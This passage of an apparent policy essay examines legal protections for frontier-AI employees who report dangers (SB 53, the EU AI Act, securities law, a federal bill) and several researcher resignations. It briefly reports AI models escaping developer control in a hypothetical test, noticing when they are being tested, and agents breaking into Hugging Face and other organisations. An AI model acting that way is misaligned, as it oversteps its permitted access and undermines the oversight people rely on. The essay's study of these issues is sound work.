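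In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. xAI probably counts as large now that SpaceX owns it. Labs rarely publish how much computing power they use to train a model, so employees may not be able to confirm from public sources that the law covers their company.

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to covered employees, those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes a loss of property, so a broad reading covers anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or even just the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide which applies.

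The company must tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice at work, or send each of them a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. An employee who has received the written notice has some evidence that the company considers them covered. A poster doesn't provide this evidence, because everybody in the building can see it, covered or not.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

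- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious dangers. If a criminal directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the attack doesn't count, however much damage it does. A model that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents doesn't count either. The final text also seems to exclude a model that gives excellent advice on conventional explosives, an example LawAI used to criticize an earlier draft. The California Legislature specified that a fall in the value of shares isn't property damage, so an employee can't count investors' losses toward the $1 billion.

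SB 53 doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. An evaluator who estimates a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths can't tell from the text whether that risk is "material". LawAI worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will deter people from reporting.

The employee may report the danger to California's attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. Inside the company, they may tell anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't list journalists, outside researchers or testing organisations such as METR. Nothing in its text explicitly protects employees who warn the public, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*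 describes it as doing so.

To have this protection, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but doesn't have to be right. Ganz and Koch describe the usual test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same in those circumstances.

To use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, a covered employee only has to believe in good faith that there is such a danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

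An employee can be entitled to use the anonymous channel without being protected from retaliation. Suppose an evaluator honestly but carelessly misreads a test result and reports it through the channel. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but LawAI concludes that the evaluator has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them, because they lacked reasonable cause. The law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them.

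### Reporting a broken law in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects a much larger group. Any employee in the state may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. They may tell any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The agencies include the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' incident reports but isn't among the recipients SB 53 lists for employees' warnings about catastrophic risk.

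SB 53 made this older protection much more useful by turning some of the labs' promises into legal duties. Any employee, even a recruiter, can now report a large developer for ignoring its safety framework or making materially misleading statements about following it. They can also report any frontier developer that misses the 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Before SB 53, an engineer who could prove that the company had skipped a promised test might still have been unable to show that it had broken the law.

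Section 1102.5 also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. In some states, according to Ganz and Koch, an employer can argue that a safety researcher who raised an alarm was only doing their job and so isn't a whistleblower. SB 53's provision on catastrophic risk doesn't repeat Section 1102.5's wording about job duties, so an evaluator whose warning concerns both a danger and a violation has good reason to mention both.

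### Proving retaliation

Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and even she may have no evidence of the managers' motives.

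SB 53 makes such a case easier for covered employees. They must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can also grant temporary relief during the case, such as keeping the employee in the job, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. SB 53 might not have helped the OpenAI executive, though, since harm to children from a chatbot would usually happen in many separate incidents.

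California law also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and the employer has to show otherwise, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The official fines are small. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, about as much as Anthropic made in sales every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million applies to its transparency duties, not to retaliation. A lawsuit could cost a lab more, because the employee can seek damages.

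### Reporting to the European AI Office

Dangerous conduct is more likely to be illegal in the European Union, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and manage those models' risks. Kodama and Chen explain that these requirements generally apply to any company that used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train a model deployed in the EU. Employees who see their company ignore a serious risk may therefore also be able to point to a legal violation.

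The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has an online tool for whistleblowers. The tool was already open when Kodama and Chen wrote their guide in January 2026, but legal protection for reporting violations of the AI Act was due to start only in August, under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. It was to cover employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. Under the directive, an authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, according to Ganz and Koch. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects family members. That would be valuable in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

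An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before this protection was due to begin. The National Law Review reports that the law postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models, so the delay doesn't by itself imply a delay in whistleblower protection, but anyone relying on the August 2026 date would need to check the amended text to confirm it.

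Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also commit not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe. The Code's examples of retaliation include dismissal, legal action and bad performance reviews. The wording isn't limited to employees or to contracts under EU law, and it covers risks as well as violations. But it is a commitment by the company, and it's doubtful that a contractor in California could sue over it.

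### What US securities law adds

Securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors, so it covers an AI danger only indirectly. If a lab tells investors that it has tested a model thoroughly, employees who know that it hasn't may have evidence of fraud. They would also need to show that the missing tests were important enough to affect an investor's decision.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. A confidentiality agreement can break the rule even if it never silenced anyone. The rule also covers companies that aren't publicly traded, so whistleblowers could invoke it against OpenAI's agreements in 2024.

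Employees of listed companies have further protection under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids retaliation against people who report shareholder fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Department of Labor at first read the section narrowly. Gitau and colleagues write that this led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries in 2010. Without that change, staff at Google DeepMind and xAI might have had no claim. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

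Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so its staff can now use section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, while OpenAI's staff generally can't. Sarbanes-Oxley also makes it a federal crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. This applies whether or not the company is listed, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

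The SEC can also pay rewards for reports of securities fraud. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites settled charges against two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. A case about a concealed danger would be different and might be harder for the SEC to prove.

### Four people who know about the same test result

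Suppose a test suggests that a model could escape its developer's control and disable hospital computers, killing more than 50 people. The developer hasn't released the model or reported the result to any authority, but its staff already use the model internally. Four people know about the result: a safety evaluator and a product engineer who are employees in San Francisco, a self-employed contractor there who helped design the test, and another evaluator who is an employee in London.

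The lab's silence may be legal. Nobody has been hurt, and if the model misbehaved only in a test designed to provoke it, the result isn't a critical safety incident. The lab also has to send the state a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but the next one may not be due for two months.

| Person | Whom they may tell if the lab has broken no law | Whom they may tell if the lab has broken the law | Main uncertainty |
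|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator, San Francisco | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Also any other government agency | Whether Congress is a "federal authority" |
| Product engineer, San Francisco | The same people, but only if she is a covered employee | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Whether her work makes her covered |
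| Contractor, San Francisco | Nobody under California law | Nobody under California law | Whether a court would treat him as an employee |
| Evaluator, London | Her employer, a lawyer, and some official bodies under British law | The same | Which official body is responsible for this danger |

The San Francisco evaluator's main difficulty is trade secrets. If the lab has broken no law, the federal immunity doesn't apply to her report. A lawsuit against her would probably count as retaliation under SB 53, but no court seems to have decided this. She can lower the risk by describing what the model did and leaving out how the lab built it.

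Whether the engineer is covered depends on her job. If she maintains the filters that block dangerous requests, she can argue that she addresses the risk of critical safety incidents. If she isn't covered, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken a law, and she may not be able to get the evidence. For example, the lab might leave the test result out of its next summary, but she may never see the summary because it is confidential.

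The engineer could look for a violation she can observe. If the published framework requires the lab to suspend internal use after such a result, and her colleagues are still using the model, she has grounds to report the lab. She could also tell the evaluator, who is free to go to the attorney general. But if the evaluator has no authority to investigate, the law may not protect her for telling them.

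California's whistleblower laws protect only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company under a long contract might persuade a court to treat him as an employee, but he would learn whether the court agreed only after losing the work. If an agency employed him, section 1102.5 might protect him from retaliation by the agency, but the lab could still ask the agency to replace him. If the lab has signed the Code of Practice, he could send the result to the European AI Office and rely on the lab's promise not to retaliate.

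The London evaluator can't use SB 53, because California's Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law. The EU's directive doesn't help her either if her contract is under British law. But Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. It does so even if nobody has broken a law, and in this respect she is better off than the engineer in San Francisco. The Act's conditions are lightest for telling an employer or a lawyer and strictest for telling the press. The British government keeps a list of official bodies that may receive reports, but it isn't obvious which of them handles concerns about an AI model that might escape.

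An employee may also find that the AI Office can't do much. Kodama and Chen quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A lab could argue that an unreleased model is outside the Act, even though its staff use it every day.

Any of the four could report the lab to the SEC if it had misled investors about the danger. American protection against retaliation might not cover the evaluator in London, because she works abroad.

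### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, would give the contractor much the same rights as the San Francisco evaluator. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the Senate version, S.1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to Congress's official record of the bill. The House version is H.R.3460.

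The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security weaknesses that might let outsiders, such as foreign powers, acquire AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security might have qualified on this ground. In each case, the person reporting would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed.

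The bill would protect employees who report to supervisors, colleagues with the authority to act, regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. The company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement or a compulsory arbitration clause against someone who made a protected report. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. In most cases they would have at least six years to file a claim. The bill offers no rewards for reporting.

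Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to amend it. They object mainly to the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to prove that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The phrase has a sensible purpose, since a company that has already dealt with a danger properly shouldn't have to answer for it again. But employees who can't see everything the company is doing would have to guess whether the law protects them.

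The bill also leaves out violations of state law, although the states have passed most of the rules on frontier AI. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection. And the bill doesn't cover people at outside testing organisations who see a lab's unreleased models under an agreement with the lab. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone with access under a written agreement.

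Double back pay may be less generous than it sounds. The median total pay of an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44% to 57% of it is equity. If half is equity and a court doubles only the salary, an engineer out of work for a year would receive about $557,000, the same as if they had stayed. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options aren't wages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

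The proposed amendments would also allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $680 million, based on its annualized third-quarter revenue. Other amendments would ban contracts that discourage reports, let courts protect an employee's job during a case, and allow foreign workers to stay in the country while a complaint is pending.

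Advocates are less sure about warnings to the public. Gitau and three co-authors want the law to protect such warnings when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Two of the four, Ganz and Koch, advised against such a provision in their own guide the same month, because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500. In late September Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill has organised support, including a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the responsible committee, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. But it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

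*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Half of the bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so someone may well reintroduce it, but it would have to go through committee again.

Another proposal in Congress could affect the state protections. The House package that includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill on severe AI risks, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a floor vote might come in December. If California's safety duties disappeared, employees there could no longer report violations of them, but they could still report violations of the federal duties that replaced them, since section 1102.5 also covers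 federal law. It isn't clear what would happen to SB 53's separate protection for reports of catastrophic risk.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. The product engineer in the example and the contractor would therefore each have a better claim to protection if they worked in New York.

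New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and it requires more detailed safety frameworks. Both rules should give employees in New York more violations to report.

Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Good faith is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause, and the law has no threshold of 50 victims. But most people who work on frontier models are in California, so few can benefit from either state's law.

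### Has any authority acted on a report?

No authority seems to have publicly acted against a frontier lab because of an insider's report under any of these laws, including the SEC complaint about OpenAI's agreements. This is only weak evidence that nobody has reported anything, because California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. The attorney general could be investigating a report without the public knowing.

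From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or an employee's confidentiality. If it has reviewed only a few reports, it may not be able to publish much more than their number.

An authority that receives a report may also lack the power to act on it. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks SB 53's transparency rules, and can pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. But LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The lab could lawfully keep using the model even after the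 San Francisco evaluator reported the hospital danger with full legal protection.

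## What happens when insiders resign or go public?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and told the public that he thought the whole industry was moving too fast. Whistleblower law offered him little because he had no violation or dangerous test result to report.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He announced his departure in posts on X, which Common Dreams reprinted in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power, and said that AI developers genuinely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

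An outsider could have made most of these arguments. Coxon's main inside knowledge was that many executives and senior researchers toned down, for the press, fears he had heard them express privately. He named none of them. The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now think about whether someone is testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

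He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. Four months is too short for his account to be strong evidence in Anthropic's favour. He objected that any company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners or skip oversight steps. He had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts earnest, but decided that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people.

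The thread mentioned agreements between American labs to slow down and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models, so Fortune (2026) was a little unfair to complain that the posts left the public "unsure what to do next". But Coxon's advice has since changed. On 13 September he told NBC that Congress should let the labs regulate themselves while it worked on a long-term framework, because he thought their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down (Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*). By November he thought only political action would slow the labs, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

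He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up shares he had not yet earned. The Axios headline credited him with giving up his equity, but nobody seems to have reported what the shares were worth. He kept his equity in OpenAI, the other company he had accused. At Stanford University on 9 November he called that stake "blood money" but said he liked money, and people on social media ridiculed him. A few days later he promised to donate the full value of the stake to AI safety organisations. Leaving when he did is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

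### How colleagues and the companies responded

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, backed Coxon publicly within a day. Hubinger narrowed the claim, saying he considered the risk from present models low but was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Coxon agrees that today's AI doesn't threaten civilisation, so their warnings depend on a forecast of how fast AI will advance. Marks wrote that researchers so far have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reports.

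A company can usually suggest that someone who left was bitter or badly informed, but that is harder when its head of alignment research agrees with him. The Irish Times describes a chat among Anthropic workers in which one employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called it a good thing.

Two days after Coxon's posts, two safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, spoke publicly about their own departures. "There are no adults in the room," Engels told NBC News. Coxon may have inspired them to resign, or they may have already resigned and then decided to speak, since Mint describes them as having recently left.

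Neither company answered Coxon's posts directly. Anthropic told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged the dangers of AI as well as the benefits, a response that avoided a public quarrel and made no new commitments. It has also argued that legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate would help, which is close to what Coxon wants.

### What followed, and how much of it he caused

The posts had more than 150 million views by 10 September. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that they had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk, which grew when the labs' chief executives made their own calls for a slowdown. This increased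 attention is the best-supported effect of the resignation, since so much of the coverage was about Coxon himself.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Several were promoting plans they already had. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu called the posts "exhibit number 739" for his existing bill to require a kill switch in AI systems (International Business Times, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*).

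The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the letter united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. The timing fits, and the posts may well have helped. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave the senators another good reason to cooperate.

The Republican leaders of Congress showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI was not an issue "that we can rush into" and proposed a meeting with the companies. President Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". A senior Democratic committee member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The federal whistleblower bill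 was still pending in November, and the House package on severe AI risks was still waiting for a floor vote.

Coxon had a more direct effect in New York. City Council speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills. She asked Coxon to appear on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council might have held a hearing anyway, but it would have been very unlikely to invite a little-known pretraining researcher if he had not spoken out.

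The labs had begun moving toward a slowdown before Coxon resigned. More than 1,100 of their staff had signed the July petition for tools to pace AI development by the time The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported his departure. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary slowdowns just before the posts. Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace four days after the posts. Sam Altman agreed within hours and wrote that the subject had been "a primary topic" of discussions at OpenAI in recent weeks. Coxon may have affected when Amodei and Altman spoke, and perhaps how strongly, but they were already considering the idea.

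On 9 September, the day after he resigned, Anthropic admitted that it had been too confident about what its models believed when they broke into real organisations during tests. It also disclosed that it had searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Despite the timing, his resignation and posts can't explain the announcement, because Anthropic had found the incident that prompted the search back in August.

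Anthropic still listed its shares after the resignation. It raised more than $81 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon was outside the company's headquarters that day, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors.

### Jan Leike, Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had been "struggling for compute". Other people could check the claim about compute, and people familiar with the team later supported it.

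Leike's resignation did not get his team more compute, because OpenAI disbanded the team that month. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee later in May, but it isn't clear how much Leike had to do with that, because the company was by then also in trouble over its exit agreements. Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar research. Two years later Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and concluded that changing employers didn't solve the problem.

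Hitzig and Sharma left in the same week of February 2026. Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, explained her resignation in a *New York Times* essay, summarised by Scripps News, that objected to advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and she argued that advertising built on those conversations could influence users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". Readers could judge this argument without inside knowledge. But she wrote only that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway", so she was predicting harm more than documenting it. There is no sign that OpenAI changed its plans because of her.

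Sharma's letter was much vaguer, although he led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and probably knew a great deal. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", which Gizmodo found he explained only in a footnote about a "poly-crisis". According to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not name any decision, model or manager. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reports that he planned to study poetry and become "invisible", so he was unlikely to answer questions.

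Later that month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Sharma may have had this change in mind, but readers couldn't tell from his letter, and colleagues who opposed the change couldn't cite the letter.

Coxon's complaint about his employer was less specific than Leike's or Hitzig's, but it reached far more people, probably more because of its timing than its wording. He spoke after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies, and senior colleagues confirmed his account of what insiders believed.

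Attention doesn't guarantee results, though. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, the company gave up the disputed terms within days of the first article. Documents showed exactly what was wrong, and OpenAI could easily fix it. Coxon, by contrast, mainly demanded a slowdown across the industry, which no single company could have granted.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

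AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, naming the insider in six. All six insiders tried to raise their concerns inside the company before going outside it, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case.

Kokotajlo is one of the six. Among the other five, Frances Haugen released internal Facebook documents about harm from its products. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google for explanations about a censored search engine for China, then resigned over it. Google later ended the project. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru after executives blocked publication of her research on AI ethics. Shane Jones complained that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, which contributed to a recall of two million vehicles.

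"Some change" covers very different results. Google stopped the project Poulson opposed. Microsoft updated some safety features but kept Jones's product on the market. AIWI credits Gebru's case with contributing to a responsible AI unit at Google, but she lost her job.

Famous cases tend to be successful ones, so the success of all six doesn't show how often insiders succeed. Kokotajlo is the only one of the six who worked for a company whose main business is frontier models. Krupski could point to a fault in a car that regulators knew how to recall, but an employee who fears a model that doesn't exist yet has nothing comparable to show them.

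AIWI gives whistleblowers too much credit for some legislation. It says that Haugen's testimony directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. But the European Commission had proposed the first in December 2020, and Britain had published a draft of the second in May 2021, months before she went public, so she could have influenced only later versions. AIWI also says in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's SB 53, but its statement elsewhere that the direct link is unknown is safer.

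All 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure. Its named cases don't include Leike, Hitzig or Sharma, however, so this conclusion depends on who counts as a whistleblower. One of the strongest official reactions followed the leak of a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The document made the complaint hard to deny, as a document also did in Kokotajlo's case. After its publication, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

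### Thirty whistleblowers outside the AI labs

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020, in 15 industries including energy, intelligence and finance. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, collecting details from interviews, news reports and academic work.

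| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had moral motives, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had financial motives | 27% |
| Reported inside the organisation first | 50% |
| Ended by reporting to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
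| Career benefited | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because some information is missing. The lower figure counts only the cases with clear evidence, and the upper one also counts every unclear case.

Motives are the hardest to establish, because whistleblowers like to appear selfless and reporters like to write about heroes. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to reduce this bias. They also found that many people had more than one motive, so a manager can't prove a critic wrong by showing that the critic has a grudge. Money may matter more than the 27% suggests, since only four of the 30 had used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, perhaps above the 10% to 30% of a penalty that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays, because lab employees may be giving up lucrative careers.

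At least 77% of the sample made their first report while still working for the organisation. Most had difficulties afterwards. Four people received death threats, and two of the four who sought anonymity lost it. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40%.

Beri and Baker point out that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, and that it favours famous cases. The low share who sought anonymity is probably misleading, because anonymous sources are less likely to become famous. The focus on famous cases could distort the figures on retaliation in either direction, since a dramatic dismissal attracts reporters, but publicity can also discourage an employer from punishing someone.

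The results may not transfer well to frontier labs. At least 90% of the people in the sample understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. It was most often fraud or a safety violation and had usually gone on for years, whereas Coxon was warning about something that hadn't happened. The typical whistleblower was also about 44 and worked for an organisation with tens of thousands of employees, while a lab researcher may be in their twenties and hold shares worth more than their house.

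In other ways the comparison could understate the problem. Beri and Baker note that the AI industry is tight-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends along with a job. Social pressure was already a deterrent in at least 47% of their cases.

### Staying or leaving

In the 2025 post *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a case for staying. He imagined a lab whose leaders don't take the danger seriously but which employs about ten people who do. He argued that those ten could still reduce the risk if they concentrated on measures that need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. After resigning, they could no longer install monitors or notice failed tests.

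Events at OpenAI and Anthropic largely support Shlegeris, including his condition about cost. Anthropic's safety team got its extra week of tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Superalignment team didn't get the compute it needed, though it had more than twice the ten people Shlegeris describes. Two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring, but the company made monitoring compulsory only after the break-in at Hugging Face, and doing so took a fairly large amount of compute. If safety requires something very expensive, such as not training the next model, ten careful people probably can't achieve it by being helpful.

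Employees who stay also risk deceiving themselves. Coxon said Anthropic's staff keep building because they believe nobody else will act as responsibly. An employee who stays because a less careful person would take the job is making the same argument about a single position. The argument may be correct, but it can be used to justify staying through almost any decision, and the employee has a financial incentive to believe it because more shares vest each quarter.

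The main argument for leaving is that people shouldn't contribute to work they think could kill people. This applies more strongly to Coxon, whose work on pretraining made the models stronger, than to Hubinger, who studies how to make them safe. A pretraining researcher needs another reason to stay, such as a realistic chance of moving to safety work or influencing how the company trains its models.

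But one resignation barely slows a lab. Anthropic's workforce grew by an average of about seven people a day between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Coxon, a core contributor to GPT-4o, may have been harder to replace than most, but his departure probably didn't delay a model. The moral argument doesn't depend on slowing the lab, since a person can refuse to take part in something without expecting to stop it.

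Leaving also makes it easier to speak, but only somewhat. While working at Anthropic, Hubinger said nearly everything Coxon said. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has also warned publicly about extinction without resigning. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests that discussing the company's work with outsiders is riskier for staff than giving such warnings, even if they deny sharing secrets. Resigning wouldn't fully remove that risk, because confidentiality agreements continue after a person leaves.

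Former employees can criticise the company's leaders without fear of dismissal, and they gain some credibility from having given something up. But their knowledge goes out of date. In November Coxon accused Anthropic of planning to let AI build its own successors as early as 2027. He had left two months earlier, and outsiders couldn't tell whether he knew this from his time there or was inferring it from public statements.

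Employees can revisit the decision to stay or leave. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, urged those who remained at the labs after Coxon left to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Part of that leverage is being able to resign, which an employee can do only once at each company. Some people also come back, as Paul Christiano did when he joined OpenAI's board.

Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work directly reduces the danger, but people can hold such a belief through a long series of small disappointments. An employee could write down in advance which decisions would make them resign, and give the list to a friend who doesn't own shares in the company.

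## What can employees do together?

In November 2023 the threat of several hundred resignations forced OpenAI's board to reverse a decision within days.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days before he signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

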